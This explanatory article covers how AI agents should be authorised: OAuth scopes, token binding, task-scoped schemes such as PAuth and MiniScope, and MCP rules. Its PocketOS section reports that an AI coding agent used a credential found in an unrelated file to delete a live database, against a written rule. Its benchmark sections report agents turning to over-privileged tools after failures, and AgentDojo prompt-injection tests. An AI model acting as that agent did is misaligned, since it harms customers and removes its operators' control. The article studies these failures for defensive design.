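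A business may instead hold an API key, for example for a chatbot that answers members on the gym's website. The key doesn't identify the member using the chatbot, so the chatbot's code has to work out whose bookings it may access. In the earlier example, a mistake in that code could affect any of the gym's 6,000 weekly reservations, whereas a member's login covers only three. If a provider issued one key for 500 gyms of that size, the key would cover three million reservations a week.

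A delegated token stands for the part of a user's authority that the user has granted to a particular program.

| Credential | What the server can tell | What a mistake can reach | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or session cookie | The member, but not that an agent is acting | Everything in the member's account | Change the password or end the session |
| API key | The application or business, but not the customer | Every booking the business can manage | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
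| Delegated token | The member, the agent's software and the permissions granted | Whatever those permissions cover in the member's account | Revoke that agent's access |

The third column assumes that the server checks ownership. At the gym it apparently didn't for cancellations, so one member's login reached everyone's reservations.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single request. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the company's account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

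The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to send a `volumeDelete` mutation to Railway's GraphQL API. The volume turned out to hold the live data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

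On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Like the person on the gym's waitlist, these customers had never dealt with the agent. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the missing data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

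Both companies agree that the token was valid and that the API worked as Railway had designed it, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so each one was "effectively root", with full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens did exist. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page had not made the choice obvious.

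Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so a staging token could not have deleted the live volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* reports that a project token can do anything within its environment, so a token for changing a live site's domain settings could also delete that site's data. Railway let customers limit a token to one environment but not to particular operations, and its documentation still lists no API token that can be limited to particular operations.

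The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a written rule against destructive commands. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model composed the explanation after the event. It is clearer that the rule failed, since the agent had it in its instructions and sent the request anyway.

Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, as its website already did. It also offers agents a separate server with a fixed set of tools, where the user chooses which projects to share. An agent that can read the user's files could still ignore these tools and send its own request with any token it found there, as this one did. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

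An agent's real permissions are those of every credential it can read. If *G*₁ is the set of operations allowed by the token its user gave it, and *G*₂ to *G*ₙ are those allowed by other credentials within its reach, then the agent can perform

*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ

where ∪ combines the sets. A booking agent with a carefully limited token, running on a gym receptionist's computer, can still cancel anyone's class if it can read the receptionist's session cookie. The agent needs an account or machine of its own, without those files, for the limited token to mean much.

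### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Suppose member 2207 wants to use an invented agent called FitHelper. The process usually goes like this:

1. FitHelper's developers register it with the provider, which gives it a client ID.
2. FitHelper's runtime generates a long random string and computes its hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the string. It then opens the provider's authorisation page in the member's browser, with the client ID, the hash and the requested permissions in the address.
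3. The member logs in on that page, reads the request and approves it.
4. The provider sends the browser back to FitHelper with a short-lived code that works once.
5. The runtime sends the provider this code and the original random string. The provider hashes the string and compares the result with the hash from step 2, so a thief who intercepted only the code cannot use it.
6. The provider returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the runtime can exchange for new access tokens without involving the member.
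7. The runtime attaches the access token to every request it sends to the booking API.

FitHelper never receives the password. The sample response for step 6 in Railway's *Login and Tokens* contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a list of its granted scopes.

Step 3 relies on a person reading the page, but an agent that controls a browser where the member is already logged in might press the approve button itself. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* warns that Railway may skip the page for someone who has already approved the same or broader permissions, unless the program requests it.

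### What a token can limit

Some access tokens are random strings that the server looks up in a database. Others contain the information themselves, with a signature that reveals any tampering. FitHelper's token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example",
  "sub": "member:2207",
  "client_id": "fithelper",
  "aud": "https://api.provider.example",
  "scope": "timetable:read reservations:create",
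  "exp": 1789030800
}
```

The first three lines identify the token's issuing server, the member and the agent's software. The scope lets FitHelper read the timetable and make reservations. A `cancelReservation` call with this token should fail, even for the member's own class.

A scope that permits cancelling doesn't limit whose bookings the agent may cancel, so it can't replace an object-level check. The scope is only one condition in the server's cancel rule. Naming the scope `reservations:cancel:own` would change nothing unless the server looked up the booking's owner.

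The `aud` line gives the token's audience, the server that should accept it. Suppose a restaurant search service and the gym's provider trust the same login server, and the member gives the restaurant service a token. If the service passed that token to the booking API, the API would reject it because the audience is wrong. The booking API has to make this check itself, since the token's signature would still be valid.

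The last line sets the expiry time, here 7 pm in Melbourne on 10 September 2026. Abdelwahab describes the token at PocketOS as long-lived. A one-hour token left in an old file would have expired long before the agent found it. Expiry does little to stop an agent that already holds a working token, since the deletion at PocketOS took seconds.

Booking agents also have to wait for bookings to open, which makes short token lifetimes awkward. If a member asks on 20 August for a class whose booking opens on 10 September, the agent needs access three weeks later, perhaps while the member is asleep. A one-hour access token will have expired long before then. The agent therefore needs a refresh token that lasts at least three weeks, and anyone who steals it can keep obtaining new access tokens. The provider can reduce the danger by limiting the refresh token to the same narrow scopes.

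Revocation withdraws access before a token expires, but how fast it works depends on the kind of token. According to Railway's guide to authentication, deleting one of its API tokens takes effect immediately. When a user revokes an OAuth program's access, its refresh tokens stop working at once, but access tokens already issued can work for up to an hour. An agent sending one request a second could make 3,600 more requests in that hour. A server can prevent this by checking every token against a central list, which adds work to each request. A provider might reasonably do that for cancellations but not for reading the timetable.

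### Tying a token to its holder

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen copy less useful. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes it as a way to tie tokens to their sender and detect replayed ones.

The agent's runtime first creates a private and public key pair. As Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP* explains, the runtime signs a short proof with the private key when it requests a token, and the provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each later request, the runtime sends a fresh proof signed with the same private key. The server checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint. Someone who copied only the token from a log file cannot produce the proof without the private key.

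The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. In GraphQL, bookings and cancellations both go to `/graphql` with the same method, so a proof made for a booking would also be valid for a cancellation. The server therefore has to reject any proof it has already received.

DPoP also doesn't limit the agent that holds the key, so FitHelper can still sign a mistaken request. In a case like PocketOS, DPoP would have helped only if the private key had been kept where the agent could not use it, such as in a separate program or a security chip that required the user's approval.

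### Naming both the user and the agent

A larger agent service may have several parts. For example, FitHelper's planning program might receive the member's token and pass the job to a smaller program that only makes bookings. If the planner hands over its token, the booking program gets all of the planner's permissions, and the provider can't tell which program sent a request.

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, offers an alternative. (An RFC is a numbered document in the series that carries internet standards.) The planner sends the authorisation server the member's token, together with a credential that identifies the booking program, and requests a new token. The result can have a smaller scope, a different audience and a line naming the program that is acting:

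```
{
  "sub": "member:2207",
  "act": { "sub": "fithelper-booker" },
  "scope": "reservations:create"
}
```

The server can now apply the last column of the gym's permission table, which gives an agent fewer powers than the member it acts for. If the booking program passes the job on to another program, the new token can list the earlier programs inside the `act` entry. Under RFC 8693, the server must consider only the current program, not the earlier ones, when it decides whether to allow a request.

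Naming the agent in a token doesn't limit what the agent can do. A token that identifies both member 2207 and FitHelper but has every scope allows as much as the member's login, although the provider can trace and revoke it more easily. To limit the agent, someone has to request a smaller scope, and the authorisation server has to refuse any exchange that would enlarge it.

### Describing one booking in the request

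Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396, let a program describe the access it wants in more detail than a scope can. Instead of asking for permission to make reservations, FitHelper could ask for one place in one class:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "gym_reservation",
  "locations": ["https://api.provider.example"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "classId": "8841",
  "memberId": "2207",
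  "maxReservations": 1
}]
```

The standard requires the `type` field and defines a few other common fields, including `locations` and `actions`. The provider defines the remaining fields for each type and must refuse types it doesn't recognise. The authorisation page could then show the question "Allow FitHelper to book you into Thursday's 6 pm spin class, once?", which is much easier to judge than "Allow FitHelper to manage your reservations?"

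After approval, the provider attaches these details to the token, and the booking API has to enforce them. For `createReservation`, the API would compare the class and member in the request with those in the token, then count how many reservations the agent had already made with that token. The server has to keep this count because the token doesn't change when the agent uses it.

A request to cancel can likewise name a single reservation, such as 51906. The resulting token is more specific than one limited only by scope, but it doesn't show that the member owns the reservation. If FitHelper asked to cancel 51877 and member 2207 approved without recognising the number, the token would name a reservation belonging to member 3310. Members can delegate only the authority they have, so the provider must check who owns the reservation before issuing the token, and again when the agent uses it,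 in case the owner has changed.

The details also have to be known in advance, but an instruction such as "Book me into any evening class this week" gives no class number to put in the request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond OAuth* that this approach can leave users approving every call separately. One approval seems tolerable for a single booking, but a user planning a week of classes might start approving requests without reading them.

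### What booking providers offer

A token that can book but not cancel would suit many members, but several well-known booking APIs don't offer one. Square requires `APPOINTMENTS_WRITE` both to create a booking and to cancel one. In Microsoft Bookings, which businesses access through the Microsoft Graph API, `BookingsAppointment.ReadWrite.All` covers creating, changing and cancelling appointments. Cal.com, a scheduling service, has `BOOKING_READ` and `BOOKING_WRITE`, and the latter covers both booking and cancelling.

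The business also grants most of these permissions. A Square seller authorises a program to work with the seller's bookings, and a program using a Microsoft Bookings token usually acts on behalf of a member of staff. Cal.com and Calendly accounts belong mainly to the people who receive appointments, while someone booking a meeting just fills in a form. Square's narrower permission is intended for software that customers use, but the token still belongs to the seller and doesn't identify a customer. A program that uses one such token for many customers has to keep their bookings separate itself.

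Wix comes closer to what a customer's agent needs. Businesses that build websites with Wix can let customers log in as site members, and Wix issues members tokens that are separate from the site owner's. The server can then identify which customer is calling. Mindbody's optional user tokens can do the same for a gym's clients.

Customers without an account have no account access to delegate. Their agent can still fill in the public form, and it may be able to cancel using the link in the confirmation email. That link is a good credential for cancelling because it gives access to only one booking.

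If booking and cancelling had separate scopes, an agent with only the booking scope could not cancel a class it had booked by mistake, and the member might notice only after the deadline for cancelling without a fee. A provider could solve this by storing the client ID of the program that made each reservation. It could then let FitHelper cancel reservations that FitHelper had made for member 2207, but not those the member had made personally. The server would check the reservation's client ID as well as its member number.

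Railway's project tokens limit which project a program can act in, but not what it can do there. Square's booking permissions separate reading from writing, but they can't restrict access to one customer's bookings. A member's agent needs both kinds of limit, and the provider has to supply them.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and call tools on other companies' servers. A booking provider could offer an MCP server alongside its ordinary API. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories.

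The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (28 July 2026), make authorisation optional. Servers that support it over the web should use OAuth, while tools running on the user's own computer take their credentials from the environment, which can leave tokens where an agent may find them.

If an agent sends a request over the web without a token, the MCP server returns a 401 response that shows where to obtain one and should also list the scopes the operation needs. The agent's software then requests a token through OAuth and must specify which MCP server it is for. The server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass other tokens along. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July revision also requires the agent's software to check the issuer's name when an authorisation response includes it, which guards against a reply from the wrong login server.

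The protocol recommends requesting only the scopes needed, but one of its rules can work against that aim. If the first 401 response doesn't list any scopes, the agent's software should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but if a provider carelessly included cancelling, agents that only needed to book would also request permission to cancel.

The other difficulty comes from the protocol's step-up authorisation. When a token lacks a scope, the server should respond with a 403 and name the missing scope. Software acting for a user should then request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one. This avoids repeated approvals, but the permissions accumulate. If FitHelper gets the booking scope on Monday and the cancellation scope on Tuesday, it can still cancel on Wednesday, when the user has only asked it to book again.

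A provider should therefore use this response only when the user could legitimately grant the missing access. If an agent tries to cancel member 3310's reservation, no additional scope could make the request acceptable, and this response might lead the agent to request more access and try again.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026) says the current rules assume a person is there to approve access in a browser, so they fit poorly with an agent that runs on a remote computer at night or gives narrower authority to other agents. The maintainers still have to finish the rules for using DPoP, according to a more detailed roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They also plan a standard way for agents to use either their own identity or one delegated by a user, partly through token exchange. They have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

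### Work on agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, is considering how to identify agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining OAuth with existing methods for identifying programs instead of inventing a new protocol. In API Evangelist's summary of the argument, the industry has mostly solved the problem already and is now solving it again. The proposal treats fixed API keys as a poor way to identify agents and uses token exchange for delegation.

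An IETF working group has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, according to the entry for IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The working group members still seem far from agreeing on the details. Minutes of a June meeting of the OAuth group (IETF, 2026) list seven separate drafts on delegation, and participants asked whether to combine them and whether it was "way too early" to do so.

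*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 2 April on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* reports that the project is intended to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products. For a booking provider that already uses OAuth, such a guide could be more helpful than another new standard.

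All this work helps least when an agent has only its user's cookie. In May, engineers proposed another IETF group, on tracing how agents use delegated authority. In the discussion that followed, Sweeney (2026) raised the need for guidance on chains of delegation in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key. A cookie doesn't identify the agent separately from the user or limit it to a task, so the provider would first have to offer its customers a better credential to delegate.

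## Permissions derived from the user's task

A member who tells an agent "Book me into Thursday's 7 am class" wants one reservation. The nearest OAuth scope, `reservations:create`, lets the agent book any class that is open. If the invented gym runs 60 classes a week and allows each member three upcoming bookings, an agent with that scope could pick any one, two or three of them:

60 + (60 × 59)/2 + (60 × 59 × 58)/6 = 36,050

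The member asked for one of those 36,050 combinations. Task-scoped authorisation derives the permission from the stated task, so that it covers only the requested operation with its exact arguments. Developers usually have to add this themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it audited (toolkits for building agents) could restrict an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default.

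The provider could define a separate scope for every class, but Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can't solve the problem in general. Arguments combine in too many ways, amounts of money vary continuously, and some values don't exist until the task is under way.

### Whether agents use the extra power

Spare permissions matter more because agents sometimes use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Six of the models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

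Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are standard tools and three have more power than the task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one scenario, in which a user wants to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

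The standard tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. The 30% figure therefore mostly measures how agents react to failure. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but turned to one after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

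Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test on eight models in October 2026. They also recorded whether the agent ever used a powerful tool, and whether it finished the task without one:

| Model | Over-privileged, original study | Over-privileged, repeat | Used a powerful tool at any point, repeat | Finished without one, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
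| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The original measure makes some models look more careful than they are. It excludes any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried all three standard ones, although in this benchmark retrying any of them would have worked. Kimi K2.5's rate on that measure is 18%, but it eventually used a powerful tool in 87% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

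The two studies report very different rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the individual rates are a poor guide to current agents. The effect of tool failures is more consistent. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in only 8.1% of scenarios. A booking agent that has both the member's booking tool and a receptionist's override might likewise rarely use the override until the booking server times out.

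### How PAuth derives the expected calls

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), in which the server works out from the user's task which calls it should receive. For the 7 am class, it would work like this:

1. The member reads and signs the text of the task. Software on the agent's side sends it to every connected server, with descriptions of the available tools.
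2. A language model on the provider's server translates the task into a short program. A fixed grammar allows little more than tool calls, assignments, conditions and arithmetic.
3. Ordinary code, with no model involved, goes through that program and keeps only the parts that affect each call to the provider's own tools. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
4. The server turns the slices into rules and compares every call from the agent with them.
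5. If a call matches, the server carries it out. If not, it asks the user about that particular call.

If the model's program breaks the grammar, the model gets two more attempts. If both fail, the server authorises nothing in advance and asks the user about every call.

The slice for `createReservation` might look like this:

```
let timetable = gym.classes("2026-09-17")
let chosen = first(timetable, start == "07:00")
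assert chosen is not None
gym.createReservation(chosen.id, 2207)
```

The server uses the slice as a description of the one booking it will accept without asking the member, and never runs it as a program. If the 7 am class is number 8836, a request to book member 2207 into class 8836 matches the slice, but a request for class 8841, at 6 pm, does not. Because the task involves no cancelling, the server has no slice for `cancelReservation` and asks the member about any attempt to cancel.

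The member's request doesn't cover `joinWaitlist` either. If the class is full, the agent can't put the member on the waitlist without asking, even though many members would want it to. The member can avoid the question by including "or put me on the waitlist if it's full" in the original request.

The server must also check where the values in a call came from, since an untrusted agent could make them up. PAuth does this with envelopes, each containing a value and the calculation that produced it, signed by the server that supplied the value. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance exceeds $1,000. Citi returns the balance, $1,200, in a signed envelope. When the agent requests a payment, Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and accepts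 a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

The agent can't forge an envelope without Citi's private key. If a member asked for the first evening class that didn't clash with their calendar, a calendar service could sign the member's appointments in the same way, and the gym's server could then verify the agent's choice.

Sharma and colleagues write that no permission remains once the task is finished, but the matching step they describe doesn't count calls. A provider would have to prevent an agent from sending the same accepted booking or payment twice.

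### The test on 100 tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. They adapted most of them from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing whether text planted in an agent's data can hijack the agent. For each task, they first replayed the correct calls, then sent adversarial calls (634 in total) that changed an important argument, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit.

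PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and it blocked all 634 adversarial calls, meaning that the server asked the user for permission. The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, where each group of tasks had its own server and the envelopes travelled over a network.

The 100% acceptance rate applies to tasks that the researchers had rewritten. One original task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version named the colleague and both channels. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 tasks and asked the user for permission in the other 29, because those tasks left out details or referred to other documents. AgentDojo makes some tasks vague on purpose, to give attackers an opportunity, so PAuth might ask for permission less often with ordinary requests. But people also make requests like "book me into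 my usual class", which the gym's server could not translate without more information.

Even if the 634 adversarial calls were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. But the calls came from only 100 tasks, so one bad translation could let through several at once.

Much of PAuth's value is that users don't have to approve each call separately. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Approving each one would require users to check intermediate values they had never mentioned.

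### What PAuth has to trust

PAuth treats the agent as untrusted, but it assumes that the user's screen shows the real task, that the user reads it carefully before signing, and that connections are secure. It also assumes that each server reports its own data accurately (for example, that Citi gives the correct balance) and that the model on the server translates the task correctly.

The test was easier for the model than public use would be, because the tasks were clear and all the necessary tools existed. GPT-4.1 produced the translations, and three other models also made no mistakes on the parts of the test they tried. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always lead to an unnecessary question rather than a breach, because a faulty rule would have to match the attacker's arguments by coincidence. This is convincing for an attacker with an arbitrary bank account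 number, but less so for honest misunderstandings, because the agent's model and the server's model can misread a task in the same way. If a member says "next Thursday" on a Monday and both models take it to mean this week, the agent will request the wrong class and the server will accept it.

Attackers may also try to influence the task before the user signs it. When a task refers to a file, PAuth lets the agent rewrite the task with the file's contents filled in and highlighted, and the user confirms the new version. If someone has planted a false email address in the file, the user has to notice it before confirming. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader slice than the user intended.

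Every server also receives the whole task. If a member writes "Book me into Thursday's 7 am class and tell my physiotherapist my knee is worse", the gym's provider learns about the knee. Sharma and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because a server can't check an agent against the task without receiving it.

Each server's operator pays for its own translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the test. If agents made all three million weekly bookings at the hypothetical provider with 500 gyms, with one booking per task, the provider would spend between $6,000 and $114,000 a week. The cost per task may be too high for a gym booking, but it is low for protecting a bank transfer.

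### "Move me to the top"

PAuth would probably have protected the stranger on the gym's waitlist if the task was only to make a booking. If the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Bird asked about moving up, nothing in Bird's task would have implied a cancellation, so the server would have stopped to ask Bird about it.

If Bird asked first, the outcome is harder to predict. "Move me to the top of the waitlist" doesn't specify how. The server's model might find no operation that lets a member do this and produce an empty program. But its list of tools includes `cancelReservation`, and cancelling the three places ahead would move the member to the top. If the model translated the task into those cancellations, the slices would contain them, and PAuth would accept them without anyone's approval. These calls would carry out the user's task, unlike the adversarial calls in the test, which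 all departed from it.

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task is clear. They suggest that the agent could restate its interpretation and ask the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. A gym member who saw "I will cancel three other people's places" might well decline. But the member's approval would not make the cancellations legitimate, because only the people who hold those places or the gym's staff may give them up.

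The paper's distinction between access control and authorisation explains why. Access control sets limits that apply to every task, such as a cap of $500 on each payment. Authorisation, in the paper's narrower sense, determines what an agent may do for a user in a particular task. If the user says "pay $100", the agent may not pay $499, even though that is under the cap. In these terms, the gym's missing ownership check was a failure of access control, although OWASP calls the flaw broken object-level authorisation.

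A server needs both. Let *T* be the set of calls that the task implies. Then for a user *u* and a call *c*,

accept(*u*, *c*) = access(*u*, *c*) ∧ [*c* ∈ *T* ∨ approved(*u*, *c*)]

The user's task and the user's approval appear only inside the square brackets. Neither can change the value of access(*u*, *c*), which includes the ownership check. For member 2207's booking task, the rule gives these results:

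| Call from the agent | May the member do this? | Does the task imply it? | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book class 8836 for member 2207 | Yes | Yes | Books it |
| Book class 8841 for member 2207 | Yes | No | Asks the member |
| Cancel 51906, the member's own reservation | Yes | No | Asks the member |
| Cancel 51877, which belongs to member 3310 | No | No | Refuses |

The server should check access before applying PAuth. PAuth by itself never refuses a call outright, so without an ownership check it would prompt member 2207 to confirm cancelling reservation 51877, and cancel it if the member said yes.

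### Choosing permissions before the task starts

A simpler approach is to predict which types of permission a task needs and withhold the rest. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a design from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The design grants a permission only if the user's department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and company policy doesn't forbid the resulting combination of permissions.

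The test used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, denied a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

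Departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of the permissions an agent would otherwise hold, weighted by risk, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a necessary permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting tried.

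The bans on combinations were even cruder. With the classifier switched off, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

For the gym, this design could let a booking task make bookings and not cancel them, but it could not distinguish the 7 am class from the 6 pm one. Wrongly denying a permission could also leave the member worse off than if the whole task had failed. For example, if a member asks to swap Tuesday's class for Thursday's and the classifier misses the need to cancel, the agent may book Thursday's class and leave the member paying for both.

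Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, replace the prediction with a calculation. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope, which runs between the agent and the services, then finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if it requests scope *s* and 0 if not, and let *c*ₛ be the cost of that scope, which by default is the number of API methods it allows. MiniScope minimises

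Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, it requests at least one scope that allows the call. Suppose the invented gym has three scopes:

- `timetable:read` allows one method.
- `reservations:create` allows two, booking and joining a waitlist.
- `reservations:manage` allows four, including cancelling.

To read the timetable and book a class, the agent needs the first scope and either of the others. The total cost is 3 with `reservations:create` and 5 with `reservations:manage`, so MiniScope requests the narrower pair. It then asks the user to approve the pair once, for the session, or permanently. It withholds the user's real credentials from the agent and checks each call before passing it on.

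MiniScope can't produce a scope that the provider doesn't offer. Square's `APPOINTMENTS_WRITE` covers both booking and cancelling, so the smallest set of permissions that lets an agent book also lets it cancel. Zhu and colleagues also exclude from their guarantees attacks in which the agent uses a permitted tool with different arguments, such as someone else's reservation number.

Counting API methods measures power only roughly, since it gives cancelling a class and changing a payment card the same weight. Zhu and colleagues let developers use other measures instead. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is always a single best set of permissions. If two sets tie, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

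Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with computer-generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also had language models choose the smallest set of permissions without MiniScope. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. These rates aren't comparable with Noyan's 21%, because a user may be willing to grant what MiniScope asks for, whereas Noyan counted tasks that lacked something they needed.

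### Adjusting permissions as the task proceeds

An agent that waits three weeks for booking to open needs booking permission for only a few minutes at the end. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes lending agents extra permissions for short periods. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions, such as reading the timetable. It can borrow more within limits set by its owner, and each loan draws on a budget that refills slowly. When a loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

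The price per minute of the permissions on loan is

*s* × Σ *hw*

where *w* is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change or send things outside. An agent with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5 and an agent with two has 3. The system refuses the third at any price, even if the agent has already given back one of the others, because it may still remember what it read.

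In the worked example, a coding agent that has read public comments must repair some software. It borrows permission to read the code for six minutes while it finds the fault, then permission to write for another six, and spends 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The agent can see the prices, so its model can compare plans before choosing one.

The example is a simulation with settings chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often useful actions would be wrongly refused, though the researchers expect some to be. For example, an agent that has read both private code and untrusted text could not publish anything without a special exception, even if its owner wanted the code made public. Someone who hijacked the agent could also use up its budget, leaving it unable to do legitimate work.

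Short-lived permissions do little to prevent harm that takes a second, such as cancelling a stranger's booking. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

The proposal also depends on agents responding to the prices they see. The October repeat of ToolPrivBench tested part of this idea by adding a privilege level and a cost to each tool's description, with no budget to enforce them. For Qwen3.5-397B, the over-privileged rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of tasks it finished without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, because it mostly tried the standard tools first and then used a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level raised that share to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible costs can supplement enforcement but not replace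 it.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step. Before deployment, the system lists the agent's tools from its code and from test runs, and by default labels any tool that changes something as high-risk. The agent can use low-risk tools freely. It gets a high-risk tool only in the step where it requests one, and a second language model must approve the call. That model receives a summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, which makes the model harder for the agent to persuade.

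Across 500 test agents, AgenTRIM missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. Betser and colleagues then tested it on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions of them with planted attacks. Attacks succeeded less often than with any of AgentDojo's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence, which suggests that AgenTRIM did not wrongly refuse many useful calls. The researchers also report that it preserved more of the agent's usefulness than four leading rivals, but they took the rivals' results from the original papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

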